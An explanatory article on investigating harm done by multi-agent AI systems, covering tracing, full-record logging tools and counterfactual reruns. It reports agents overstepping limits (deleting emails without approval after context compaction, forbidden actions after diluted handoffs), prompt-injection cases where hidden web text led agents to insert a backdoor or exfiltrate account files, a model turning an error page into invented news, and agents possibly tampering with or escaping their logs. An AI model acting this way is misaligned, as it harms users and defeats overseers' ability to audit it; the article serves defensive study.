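# Finding out why a system of AI agents did harm

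## What ordinary logs record when agents call agents, and what they leave out

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. A program gives the model a task and a set of tools. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) divide the usual design into the model, a framework that runs the tools (reading files, querying a database, executing a script), and a control loop that carries text between the two.

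A step is one turn by one agent, and consists of what the model received and what it produced. The model's context is all the text it receives before a step, including standing instructions, earlier messages, documents and the results of tool calls. A model can use only its context and what it learned in training, so a fact missing from both cannot affect the step, even if another agent had it a moment earlier.

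In a multi-agent system, several agents pass work to one another. The text that one agent passes to the next is called a handoff, and it is often much shorter than the material behind it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that software-writing systems such as ChatDev and MetaGPT divide the work among specialised roles that exchange documents, and that later agents often see a document without the full context that produced it. Dividing the work this way is worthwhile because no agent has to repeat the planner's or the reviewer's work, but it also means that a mistake in the document becomes a premise for every agent that reads it.

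When a system of AI agents does harm, such as by deleting the wrong records or sending out a confidential file, the most readily available evidence of how it happened is usually the logs from ordinary software monitoring. Engineers developed this monitoring for web services well before anyone ran language models in a loop.

### Monitoring and tracing before agents

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter on running large services, defines monitoring as collecting and displaying real-time numbers about a system. The four it recommends most are latency (how long a request takes), traffic (how many requests arrive), errors (how many requests fail) and saturation (how close the machines are to full). The error count comes mostly from status codes. Every response sent over HTTP, the web's protocol, carries one, such as 200 for success, 404 for a missing page or 500 for a server fault.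 An alarm that counts 500s will detect a service that has stopped working.

Such numbers are less useful when one request passes through many services. A single Google search around 2010 could involve thousands of machines, run by teams that did not know each other's code. An engineer who saw only that searches were slow might not be able to guess which service was at fault. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes Google's solution. Research systems called Pinpoint, Magpie and X-Trace had tried similar ideas, but today's tracing vocabulary comes from Dapper.

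In distributed tracing, a request receives an identifier, the trace id, when it enters the system. Each unit of work for that request is recorded as a span, which has a name, a start time, an end time, its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, the span that called it. Programs pass these identifiers along with every call. A collector later gathers all spans with the same trace id and uses the parent identifiers to arrange them in a tree. Suppose a front-end server A calls B and C, and C calls D and E before it can answer. A is then the root of the tree, with B and C below it, and D and E below C. If the user waited two seconds and D's span covers most of that time, the engineer investigates D.

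A Dapper span took up 426 bytes on average. For privacy and security, it recorded the name of the procedure that one program called in another but not the data they exchanged, unless a developer chose to add a note. This hardly mattered for Dapper's main purpose. One advertising team estimated that Dapper had helped it cut response times by two orders of magnitude. Sigelman and colleagues wrote that engineers had also used it to find faults, but that it had generally worked better for performance problems and for understanding how large systems behave.

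Finding a cause in records like these depends on some assumptions, which engineers seldom had to spell out because ordinary code mostly satisfies them:

- A fault raises a signal, such as an error code, a timeout or at least an unusual delay. Google linked its collection of exception reports (the messages a program emits when it hits an error) to Dapper, so that an engineer could go from the report to the trace around it.
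- Components behave repeatably, so that a fault which occurs today will occur again when somebody is looking. Dapper at first kept about one trace in 1,024, and its designers defended this on the ground that in a busy service a notable pattern that surfaces once will surface thousands of times.
- The call path is the causal path. The lines of a Dapper tree stand for causal relationships, and an engineer who follows them from a bad result should arrive at whatever produced it.

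None of this held perfectly in 2010 either. Dapper sometimes linked unrelated events as cause and effect. When a server combined several requests into one disk write, only one of them appeared responsible for the whole write. A request could also be slow because it was queued behind others, which its own trace would not show. Sigelman and colleagues conceded that the tool was "not always sufficient for finding the root causes". For conventional software, these were exceptions that engineers could work around.

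### An invented example: the deleted accounts

The following case is invented. A company keeps a database of user accounts, some of which its own engineers created for testing. An administrator gives a multi-agent system this request: "delete test accounts idle for 90 days, except any under legal hold". A legal hold is a duty to preserve records because a court case or an investigation may need them. The agents take five steps:

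1. A coordinator passes the request on.
2. A search agent queries the database and lists 412 accounts, 9 of them flagged as on hold.
3. A summarising agent drops the flags and writes "412 idle accounts, safe to delete".
4. A checking agent, whose job is to compare the list with the request, approves it.
5. An execution agent deletes all 412.

A correct run would have deleted 403 accounts and left the nine alone. Step 3 contains a semantic error, which means the step is technically valid but wrong in meaning. The summary has the right form and an accurate count, but it leaves out a condition and adds a claim, "safe to delete", that the search result does not support.

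Here is the API log of the run, that is, the record of calls between programs, with Dapper-style spans and parent links:

```
start     span  parent  call                   status      ms
10:02:11  01    -       cleanup_request        200     21,480
10:02:11  02    01      coordinator            200      1,310
10:02:12  03    01      search_agent           200      6,240
10:02:14  04    03      accounts.query         200        880
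10:02:18  05    01      summarising_agent      200      2,950
10:02:21  06    01      checking_agent         200      3,020
10:02:24  07    01      execution_agent        200      7,800
10:02:26  08    07      accounts.bulk_delete   200      5,460
```

Every call succeeds. A run that spared the nine accounts would leave the same eight lines, with the same codes and parent links, because the bulk deletion is a single call whether it carries 412 account numbers or 403. The durations would differ a little, as they do between any two correct runs. If the log also counted deleted records, it would show 412, but an engineer could recognise the error only by knowing that the right number was 403. That number depends on the flags, which the log does not contain.

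The checking agent's log line is the most misleading. Its status of 200 means the agent returned an answer, and the status would have been the same if the answer had been a refusal. An engineer can infer that the agent approved the deletion, because the deletion went ahead, but can't tell from the log what the agent compared.

Developers of agents can record more than the invented log does, which has only identifiers, timestamps and status. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) do not count keeping those alone as recording inputs and results. Many of the agent-specific approaches they compared also keep prompts, answers and tool results, and standards for such records are taking shape. The approaches record exchanges between agents less consistently than the activity inside each agent, and fewer of them record an agent's reasoning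 or the permissions under which it acted. Wang and colleagues conclude that a detailed record of what an agent did may be less complete about why it did it.

### Errors without a signal

Conventional services can also return the wrong output with a code of 200. Google lists this among the errors a team should monitor, and says that only end-to-end tests, which send a request through the whole system and inspect the output, can detect it. Such a test works when its author knows the right output in advance. For the accounts request, the right output depends on what the database holds that morning and what the administrator's sentence means. A person or program has to read both and compare them, which was the checking agent's job in the example.

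Errors that monitoring records as successes are rare in other software but common with agents. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the software that connects applications to language models, describes a case in which an intermediary program loses one of the user's messages from the context. The model answers without that message, and the monitoring system counts the well-formed answer as a success because it checks only the HTTP code and the response time.

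*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which researchers deliberately gave agents tool results that were well formed but wrong. Methods without a verification step returned a bad answer with no warning between 13.2% and 17.6% of the time. Adding a verifier cut the rate to zero for the types of error tested, but the researchers warn against treating this as a guarantee. The verifier in the accounts example, for instance, approved the list.

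Even when a fault produces a signal, an agent can rewrite it as ordinary output. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes 22 incidents in his own personal-assistant system, which has about 40 scheduled jobs and more than 4,000 automated tests. In one, a logging bug saved an error page, with its HTTP code of 400, where the next model was supposed to get news items. The model turned the error text into an industry analysis of a crisis that had not occurred, and the system delivered it to the user as a routine digest. Wu compares such cases to gray failure, a cloud computing term for a component that degrades while failure detectors report it healthy. In Wu's cases, however, the user receives fluent text where there would otherwise be a gap.

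People reading the output caught about 70% of Wu's silent failures, after delays of between 13 hours and 60 days. That figure comes from only one system and one operator, who had an AI model draft the paper and help classify the incidents. Wu also included an incident only if the automated indicators had stayed green for a time, so the study cannot show how often agents fail silently. The incidents do show that a large set of tests and health checks can miss this kind of failure for weeks, and that someone who reads the output may notice it.

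### The same request, a different run

Ordinary debugging relies on making a fault happen again, but an agent can behave differently the next time it gets the same request. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, and a small difference early in a run can change everything after it. Zheng and colleagues add that an agent writes part of its program while it runs, turning a sentence such as "find and fix the bug in the authentication module" into a sequence of file reads, compilations and tests that no one could have listed beforehand.

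Models can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a session grows too long, many systems replace the earlier part of the context with a summary, which is called compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent was asked to review an inbox and suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The experiment had 100 sessions, combining 20 random seeds with five ways of saying "continue" after compaction, none of which authorised a deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

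The summary had lost the instruction in 28 of those 30 sessions, which makes the loss a likely cause of the deletions. In the other two, the summary kept the instruction and the agent deleted emails anyway. But 75 of the 100 summaries had lost the instruction, and 47 of those sessions ended without a deletion, so the loss was harmless more often than not. An engineer who repeated a harmful run once and saw no deletion could easily rule out the summary as a cause.

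The researchers took the idea from a real incident. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a user of the open-source agent program OpenClaw, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her mailbox and to wait for her approval, but it began deleting messages. In a post that Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, she wrote that the size of her real inbox had triggered compaction and that the agent "lost my original instruction". According to Fortune (2026), the same workflow had run well for weeks in a test inbox. This is her own diagnosis of a single event, but it closely fits the experiment, and it shows that a record of good runs may be of little use once the context grows.

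Variation between runs also undermines Dapper's argument for sampling. If a summarising agent drops a legal hold once, from one morning's list, the error may not recur often enough for sampling to catch another example. Sigelman and colleagues acknowledged that services with little traffic could trace every request. That would be safer for agents, but the traces would still consist of lines like the eight above.

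### Influence that travels in text

In the invented log, the deletion is span 08. Its parent is the execution agent, span 07, whose parent is the original request, span 01. An engineer who follows these links up from the deletion never reaches the summarising agent, span 05, because that agent didn't call anything that deleted accounts. It wrote a sentence that a later agent acted on. The start times show that span 05 came before span 07, but the coordinator, the search and the check did too, so the times alone don't show which of them led to the deletion.

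If the design were changed so that each agent called the next, the path would include every agent, including the summarising one. The parent link would then record that one agent called another, but not which sentence in the handoff changed the outcome, or that the sentence that mattered was missing.

Microsoft's training module *Design root cause analysis for agent failures* contrasts this with the older method, in which an engineer starts at the error and traces back through the function calls. It warns that in multi-agent systems, the agent that reports an error is often not the one that caused it, and errors lose context as they pass between services. In its example, also fictional, a shop's completed checkouts drop by 15%. The payment agent is suspected, but the fault is in a pricing agent that, after a change of model, sometimes writes "$99.99" where the payment software accepts only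 "99.99".

In that story the traces do lead to the faulty agent. The pricing agent took 3,200 milliseconds on average in failed checkouts against 450 in successful ones, and its error rate was 34.5% against 1.2%, so comparing good and bad runs identifies it. Tracing can find a faulty agent several steps away from the symptom if the fault also slows the agent or makes its calls fail. Leaving nine flags out of a summary, as happened in the case of the deleted accounts, does neither.

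Sometimes the cause is text that an agent read from outside the system. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to tidy up some code, searches the web for documentation, and finds a page with hidden instructions to insert a backdoor. A monitor inside the application records a successful call to "execute script", and a monitor of the operating system records a process writing to a file. Both records are accurate, but neither shows that the web page redirected the agent. Zheng and colleagues also note that an agent can start other programs through a single shell command, and that a monitor inside the application doesn't record what those programs then do.

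Sun and colleagues measured how a finding can lose its effect when one agent passes it to another. In each of their 1,296 main trials, one model correctly identified an obstacle to an action, such as a missing security approval. A second model then received the finding in a handoff and had to choose what to do without seeing the original policy. When the handoff included the obstacle in full, the second model never took the forbidden action. When the handoff had been compressed several times, the obstacle no longer functioned as an obstacle in 97.2% of cases, and the second model took the forbidden action in 31.9% of cases.

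Handoffs often still mentioned the obstacle. In one illustration, the handoff mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality that should not hold up the deadline, and the next agent acknowledges the gap and requests the forbidden send. A search of the record for the word "approval" would find it at every stage. In a separate set of trials, light summarising weakened the wording about the obstacle in a quarter of the handoffs but led to no forbidden actions, so a run can end well even when its handoffs have already distorted the information.

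The trials show that models do make the error at step 3 of the invented example, and that it can arise in the handoff itself after an earlier agent has got everything right. The percentages do not estimate how often systems in real use fail, because the tasks were synthetic, the researchers chose handoffs of the kind that might weaken a condition, and the second model had instructions to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for mere caveats.

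### What happened, which step led to it, and why

People who ask for an explanation of a harmful run may want to know what happened, among other things. In the example, the system deleted nine accounts under legal hold. The log shows a deletion at 10:02:26, but investigators have to use the database or a backup to find out how many accounts were deleted and that they were under legal hold.

They may want to know which step led to the harm. Most readers who had the text of the handoffs would point to step 3, where the flags disappear. Some would add step 4, since the checking agent was there to catch such errors. The log alone supports neither answer, because none of its entries differ from those of a correct run.

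Or they may want to know why the agent took that step. The summarising agent may have been told to be brief, its instructions may never have mentioned holds, or the model may have misread an abbreviated flag. The checking agent may have taken "safe to delete" to mean that somebody had already looked into the holds, or it may have compared only the idle period. Each of these causes would need a different repair. Reading the handoffs is enough to find where the flags went missing, but not to tell which cause was responsible.

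Engineers have long made part of this distinction. Google tells its teams that monitoring should address "what's broken, and why?", and calls the difference between the two one of the most important in the field. It adds that a single incident may have several root causes, each of which needs repair. In conventional software, an engineer who has found the faulty component can often find the reason quickly by reading its code. A summarising agent may have reasonable instructions and still write a wrong summary, so reading its instructions may not explain the error.

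Ordinary monitoring still detects many kinds of harm by agents, often sooner than a person would. Zheng and colleagues used unusual resource consumption to detect an agent that kept repeating the same failing web search. A company can also set an alarm for a harmful outcome, whichever agent causes it. For example, a rule that checks every deletion against the list of legal holds would have set off an alarm within seconds of span 08, in time to stop the system and restore the nine accounts from a backup. The engineer who answered the alarm would know what had happened but could not learn how from the trace, which would show eight successful calls.

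## Recording everything the agents saw and did

Developers of recording tools for agents tend to think that failures like the deleted accounts look inexplicable because nobody saved what the agents read, and that the remedy is to save it. Google Cloud's guide *Observability for AI agent developers* calls such data the only reliable way to understand behaviour that varies from run to run.

What a model writes depends only on its training, its context, a few settings such as temperature (which controls how randomly it chooses words), and chance. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses this formally. At step *t*, the acting agent receives an input *x*ₜ, which the system assembles from what has happened so far, and produces an output *y*ₜ. Investigators who have every *x*ₜ and *y*ₜ, and know which model and settings produced the outputs, have everything from outside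 the model that could have influenced its decisions.

The program that runs an agent can usually record everything the model was given before it acted, because the program has to send the model its whole context at each call. The main exception is when the provider stores the conversation, because the program may then hold only an identifier for it. Investigators of human error rarely have such a complete record. A nurse who gave a wrong dose, for example, can't list everything she read, heard and remembered in the minute before.

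Many records of failed runs still contain only the agents' outputs. This makes failure attribution, which means naming the agent and the step responsible for a failed or harmful run, harder. Chen and colleagues examined Who&When, an earlier collection of 184 failures, and found that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of them from outputs alone. The researchers reran the original system for one case to restore the missing inputs, and most of the ambiguity disappeared.

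### What a full record holds

Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a collection of failed runs whose format is a good model for a full record. Each record includes the run's task, a list of the agents with their instructions and tools, and the system's design and code. For each step, it includes the step number, the agent's name, the complete input and the output. If the agent used a tool, the record also includes the tool's name, the arguments, the result and whether the call succeeded.

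A record of a system in daily use would also need the exact version of the model, because a program may request a model by its general name and get an answer from a particular dated release. It would need every read and write of the agents' memory, the text that some agents store in one run and load in another. A misleading note stored in March can affect a run in May, and a trace of the May run alone would start too late to show how the note was written. Besides parent links, the record needs links from each step's output to the later contexts it entered.

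Here is what such a record might contain for steps 3 and 4 of the deleted-accounts example. The details are invented, like the rest of the case.

```
step 3    summarising_agent
  instructions   "Summarise the search result in one short line."
  input          request: "delete test accounts idle for 90 days,
                   except any under legal hold"
                 from step 2: 412 rows, 9 with legal_hold = true
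  output         "412 idle accounts, safe to delete"
                 attached: 412 account numbers
  tool calls     none
  memory         nothing read, nothing written
  sent to        step 4, step 5

step 4    checking_agent
  instructions   "Compare the list with the request. Approve or refuse."
  tools          none available
  input          request (as above)
                 from step 3: one line and 412 account numbers
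  output         "Approved"
```

The semantic error is now easy to find. In step 3, the agent received nine flags but included none in its output, and nothing it received supported the words "safe to delete". The record also narrows down the cause. The agent probably did not misread an abbreviation, because the search result spelled the flags out in full. It also had the request, including the exception, in its context. The instruction to write one short line may have led it to leave out the holds, but the record can't confirm this.

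The input to step 4 matters even more, because it shows that the checking agent never received the flags. The agent also had no tool to look them up. An engineer who saw only the output, "Approved", might blame a careless checker and try a better model, but that model would have lacked the flags too. The repair is to send the checker the search result. Chen and colleagues say the main reason to record inputs is that investigators can then distinguish an agent that reasoned badly from one whose information was lost or altered before it arrived.

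### What the common standard records by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains shared formats for monitoring data, including traces made of spans, like Dapper's. Its conventions for generative AI define the name and meaning of each field in a record of what a model or agent did, so one company's software can read records saved by another's. The working group for these conventions started in April 2024, according to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a guide by the database company Greptime. The group first covered calls to models and later added agents, tools and the results of quality checks.

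The conventions are still unfinished. OpenTelemetry's short notice *Moved* refers readers to a separate repository for them. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the software company TrueFoundry, dates the move to June 2026 and adds that the new repository still had the status "Development", with no official release, as of 21 August. Field names may therefore change, and two products that follow the conventions may follow different versions.

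What matters most for explaining a failure is which fields are on by default. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, as it stood before the move, the project told developers of recording software not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields that identify the agent. Applied to the accounts run, the two documents give this division:

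| Part of the record | On by default? | What it would hold for the accounts run |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, settings, number of tokens (word fragments) in and out | Yes, where available | A long input to the summarising agent and a short output |
| Agent's name, identifier and version | Yes, where available | "summarising_agent" |
| Tool's name | Yes | The query and the bulk deletion |
| Standing instructions | Only if switched on | The order to write one short line |
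| Messages to and from the model | Only if switched on | Nine flags going in, and a sentence without them coming out |
| Tool arguments and results | Only if switched on | The 412 rows with their flags, and the 412 numbers sent for deletion |

With the default settings, the engineer would learn little more than from the eight-line log. She could see that the summarising agent turned a long input into a short output, but it does that when it works correctly too. Search queries and the lists of documents they return are also not recorded by default, so if an agent acted on a poisoned web page, the record would omit the page.

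OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a walkthrough that uses Microsoft's coding assistant VS Code Copilot, shows how a single setting can add the full prompts, the standing instructions, and the arguments and results of tools to the record. A user has to turn on this content capture before the failure, because content that was never saved can't be recovered afterwards. The conventions also allow recording software to shorten long messages. If it cut the search result after the first hundred rows, the record could lack some of the nine flags even with content capture on.

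Greptime describes another gap, which the conventions have partly closed. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to outside programs. The agent's side and the tool's side used to produce separate traces with different ids, so an engineer could not tell which request had led to which database operation. Version 1.39 added conventions for both sides to pass along the same identifiers, which joins the two traces into one tree, but only if both sides adopt the conventions. Wang of TrueFoundry points out that even with a shared vocabulary, a step appears in the trace only if the software that runs it emits a span.

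### Recording from inside the agent and from outside it

Recording software can run as part of the agent's own program, where it has direct access to prompts and plans. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, propose a logging framework of this type for agents written in Python. It wraps the agent's operations without changes to the agent's code. Whenever the program calls an operation, the wrapper writes a start event, runs the operation, and then writes either a completion event with the duration or an error event. The framework divides its records into three kinds:

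- Operational records cover the operations the agent's program carried out, with their arguments, results and timing.
- Cognitive records cover the exchanges with the language model, including any reasoning or plan that the model wrote out.
- Contextual records cover exchanges with outside systems, such as web requests, database queries and file access.

All three carry the same trace id and precise timestamps, so an engineer can start from a database deletion, find the operation that requested it, and then read the plan the model wrote just before. That plan is in the cognitive records, which have no equivalent in ordinary tracing.

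In several places, the framework saves less than the full content of these records. The operational records hold summaries of arguments and results. For a database query, the contextual record holds the structure of the query and the number of rows. In the accounts example, it would show 412 rows but not the flags. Evidence of step 3 would therefore have to be found in the cognitive records. AlSayyad and colleagues introduce these as including raw prompts, but the stored fields they list are excerpts of the model's thoughts, plans and reflections. An excerpt could omit the flags, as the summarising agent did. AlSayyad and colleagues describe a design but do not test it on failed runs, and they call its overhead low without giving a measurement.

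AgentSight, the system that Zheng and colleagues built, instead observes the agent from outside. It uses eBPF, a facility that lets small, safety-checked programs run inside the core of the operating system. One of these programs reads the agent's traffic with its model at the point where the agent's computer encrypts or decrypts it, which yields the prompts and answers in plain text. Another records what the machine does, such as starting programs, opening files and connecting to other computers. AgentSight then has to work out which action on the machine came from which answer by the model, and Zheng and colleagues combine three kinds of evidence:

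- Process lineage. AgentSight keeps a family tree of running programs, so it can assign a file change to the agent even if a program started by another program made it.
- Timing. It looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds after the model's answer.
- Matching arguments. If the answer contains a file name, web address or command, and the same text then turns up in an action, AgentSight links the two.

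A second language model analyzes the joined record and flags anything suspicious. In one test, Zheng and colleagues told a coding agent to download and build a software project. The project's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent read the file that lists the machine's user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, covering the page visit through the transfer. The second model classified this as an attack with high confidence because the actions did not fit the task. In another test, six coding agents working on the same project produced 3,153 events even after merging. These showed that agents were delaying each other by locking files that others needed, which a monitor inside a single agent would have missed.

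Zheng and colleagues also timed a coding agent, Claude Code, on three tasks with and without AgentSight. AgentSight slowed the agent by 3.4% for studying a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling, an average of 2.9%. They ran each task only three times in each condition, and agents vary from run to run, so the exact figures are uncertain, though a large slowdown seems unlikely. It is less clear whether AgentSight's links are usually right. Timing and matching text are good evidence of a connection, but two things can happen within half a second of each other by coincidence, and three case studies can't show how often the links are wrong.

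In the accounts run, AgentSight would capture the text that exposes step 3, because the summarising agent's input and output both pass through a call to a model. Its automatic links would be less helpful, because they connect a model's answer to an action on the machine, and dropping nine flags is not such an action. A person or the second model would have to notice that something in one prompt was missing from the next.

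### How much a fuller record helps

To measure the value of full records, Chen and colleagues collected 380 runs of three systems, and 220 of those runs failed. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, failed 85 times, and Magentic-One, in which a coordinator directs a fixed team, failed 91 times. Both answered questions that require web searches and other tools. SWE-Agent, which repaired faults in software, failed 44 times. It is a single agent, but the researchers treated its planning and tool use as separate components. They counted a wrong answer or a repair that did not pass its tests as a failure, so the study concerns unsuccessful work and not harm as such.

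The researchers did not alter the systems in order to record them. They placed a small program between each system and its model, which saved every request and answer and passed them on. Three experts then named the component and the decisive step for each failure, the step being the earliest point at which failure had become inevitable. An AI model tried to reach the same answers. In the main test this was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could list all outputs, open the input and output of any one step, and submit a verdict. It also knew the correct answer to the original task. The researchers repeated the test with parts of the record removed:

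| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No information on the run as a whole (agents' configuration, system design) | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Inputs matter more than configuration for finding the step, though removing either lowers both scores. A simpler method, in which GPT-4o read the whole trace at once, showed the same pattern. Its step score fell from 28% to 16% when only outputs remained, so the benefit of full records isn't limited to one way of reading them.

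Chen and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 76%. That figure is for the step score, which rises by 13 percentage points, from 17% to 30%. The agent score rises by 22% in relative terms, from 54% to 66%. In a hundred failed runs, full traces would let the model name the right step in about 13 more cases, but it would still name the wrong one in about 70. When the researchers withheld the correct answer to the task, which would often be unavailable in practice, the scores with full traces fell to 59% for the agent and 26% for the step. A method that could also rerun the system reached 33% for the step when given the answer.

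The task is difficult partly because the standard is strict. A Magentic-One run involved 29 calls to the model on average, and a verdict one step away from the experts' choice counted as wrong. Early mistakes were also much harder to find. The model identified the decisive step in 8% of cases when it came in the first third of a Magentic-One run, compared with 52% when it came in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a poor initial plan may cause no visible trouble until a much later step fails because of it.

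These scores may reflect GPT-4o's limits more than gaps in the traces. The experts worked from the same traces and eventually agreed on a step for every failure, although their first independent choices did not always match. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a stronger model might find more in the same files. The comparison between full and partial traces holds either way, because the same model read both. But even with a complete record, somebody still has to work out which of thousands of recorded sentences mattered.

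### Volume, privacy, retention and protection

The most obvious objection to saving everything is the volume. Each call to a model usually repeats the earlier conversation, so the saved text grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If each step of a 29-step run adds 1,000 tokens to a shared context, the calls grow from 1,000 to 29,000 tokens and total 435,000, or about 1.7 megabytes at four bytes per token. By comparison, 29 of Dapper's spans would take up about 12 kilobytes.

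Most of that text is repetition. A system that stores each message once and records which messages were in the context at each step needs space for only the 29,000 new tokens, or about 116 kilobytes. AgentSight also reduces volume, by discarding inside the operating system any event that did not come from the agent or a program it started. For large systems, OpenTelemetry recommends putting the content in separate storage and leaving a reference to it on the span. It also recommends sending content to that storage whether or not monitoring keeps the span in its sample. An operator can then sample traces for performance, as Google did with Dapper, and still have the full text of a failed run, even if the failure happened only once.

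Large amounts of text are also hard for readers to use. When Chen and colleagues fed traces to GPT-4o one step at a time, it found the right step in only 17% of cases, and they suspect that the accumulated text had become too long for the model to use well. This is a reason to give investigators good search tools, like those of the best-performing method in the study. Saving less text isn't a good solution, because removing the inputs made the results worse.

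Privacy is a harder problem, because the content that explains a failure is often the content a company has most reason to protect. OpenTelemetry warns that saved messages are likely to include personal data. In the accounts example, the flags are also sensitive, since a legal hold may reveal that a person is involved in a court case. Separate storage also helps with privacy, because it lets engineers read the spans to find out why a service is slow while only incident investigators can open the conversations.

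Operators can also remove or disguise sensitive details. Before releasing their traces, Chen and colleagues filtered out file paths and possible personal identifiers, then inspected each trace by hand. They also suggest replacing some fields with hashes, which are codes computed from the text that show whether two passages are identical without revealing either. Their task was easier than most companies' because their runs used public test questions and a browser with no personal history. Filtering also requires someone to decide in advance what an investigator won't need. A filter that masked all legal information would have removed the nine flags from the record of step 3, and with them the evidence of the error.

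Even a complete record is useless if the operator has deleted it by the time somebody notices the harm. The OpenTelemetry conventions don't set a retention period, and Wang of TrueFoundry advises companies to decide how long to keep content, and who may retrieve it, before they start recording it. Some of the silent failures in Wu's system went unnoticed for up to 60 days, so a company that kept full text for 30 days would have lost the evidence for those that took longest to notice. A company might not notice that an account under legal hold is gone until a lawyer asks for it, perhaps a year later. Some operators are also legally required to keep logs. A company that can't keep everything that long could keep the full record of runs that did something irreversible, such as a bulk deletion, and discard the rest earlier, but it would then lack the full record if it later traced harm to a run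 nobody had thought important.

The last objection is that an agent, unlike an ordinary web service, might tamper with its own logs. An agent that can run commands on a machine may be able to alter or delete any file it can reach, whether by mistake during a clean-up or on purpose. AgentTrace writes its operational and cognitive records to local files from within the agent's own program. AlSayyad and colleagues call these files append-only, meaning that the logger only adds to them, but they mention no mechanism that would stop an agent with disk access from changing them. They also designed the framework so that a logging failure never interrupts the agent. This makes everyday use more dependable, but it also lets an agent carry on after logging has stopped. For an irreversible action, an operator may prefer to block the agent unless logging is working.

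Recording from outside the application gives better protection. Zheng and colleagues explicitly aim for this, because a monitor inside the application depends on the agent's cooperation. An agent can't avoid AgentSight simply by starting another program, because AgentSight monitors that program too. But AgentSight runs on the same machine as the agent, and an agent that gained administrator rights there could presumably shut it down. It is safer to send each record immediately to a different machine, where the agents' credentials don't let them change or delete anything. A recorder between the agents and their model, like the one Chen and colleagues used, could run on such a machine and would capture every model call that passes through it. It would not capture what the agents' programs did between calls, so an operator would also need records from the operating system. Neither Zheng and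 colleagues nor AlSayyad and colleagues report a test in which an agent tried to alter or escape its own record.

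## Testing causes by rerunning the agents

The full record of the deleted-accounts run cannot show whether losing the flags at step 3 caused the deletions, though a reader will probably blame that step. The later agents might have deleted the accounts even if they had received the flags. In the inbox experiment, most of the sessions that lost the user's instruction still deleted nothing. A log gives the order of events, but to find out whether one event caused another, an investigator has to change the first, rerun the agents and see whether the outcome changes.

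Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody who reads only a finished transcript can distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it. They examined a collection of 24,000 runs that test whether attackers can mislead agents. Of the successful attacks they could classify, 84.9% had reached the agent in an outside service's response, and the rest in local material such as files. The designers of the collection had put the attack in a service response in 84.6% of the classified tests, so the 84.9% figure may reflect only that choice, rather than agents trusting outside services too much.

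Mistakes are also common in runs that end well. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to look for mistakes in successful runs. Of the two newest models, one flagged mistakes in 8 of 10 runs and the other in all 10. When an investigator finds a mistake in a failed run, the agents may usually succeed despite making it.

Researchers commonly define the decisive step as the earliest one that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. Anyone who names that step from the log alone is making an untested prediction about what would have happened if it had been corrected.

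### The procedure and its statistics

A counterfactual test has four stages:

1. Restore the system to its recorded state just before the suspected step.
2. Let the agents continue many times without any change, and count the harmful runs.
3. Restore the same state, change only the suspected step, and let the agents continue many times again.
4. Compare the two rates of harm.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) lists five forms the change can take: letting the agent make the same decision again, forcing a different action, replacing a tool's result, editing the earlier history, or switching to another model from that point on.

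Let *p*₀ be the share of harmful runs among *n*₀ unchanged reruns, and *p*₁ the share among *n*₁ reruns with the change. The usual formulas for the effect and its uncertainty are:

```
effect          =  p₀ − p₁
standard error  =  √( p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀  +  p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ )
95% interval    =  effect ± 1.96 × standard error
```

Suppose an engineer applies this to the accounts example, again with invented counts. She restores a copy of the database and the agents' messages from just before step 3, then reruns the system 20 times without changing anything. The summarising agent writes a new summary each time, and the system deletes accounts under legal hold in 14 of the runs. She then replaces the summary with "412 idle accounts, 9 under legal hold", marks the nine in the attached list, and runs the later agents from that point 20 times. The system deletes accounts under legal hold in one of these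 runs.

The effect is 0.70 − 0.05, or 65 percentage points. The standard error is about 11 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 43 to 87. These formulas are crude when a count is close to zero. A more careful method combines Wilson intervals, the kind Shah uses, for the two rates and gives about 36 to 81. Either way, chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The engineer would need four times as many reruns, or 80 in each group, to halve the width of the interval.

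Six of the 20 unchanged reruns were harmless, so one harmless rerun after a change is weak evidence that the change prevented the harm. If the engineer had corrected the summary and seen the nine accounts survive a single rerun, she would have had about a 30% chance of seeing the same result without the correction. Rare harm is even harder to test, because if the unchanged system does harm in only 5% of reruns, 20 reruns will show none about 36% of the time.

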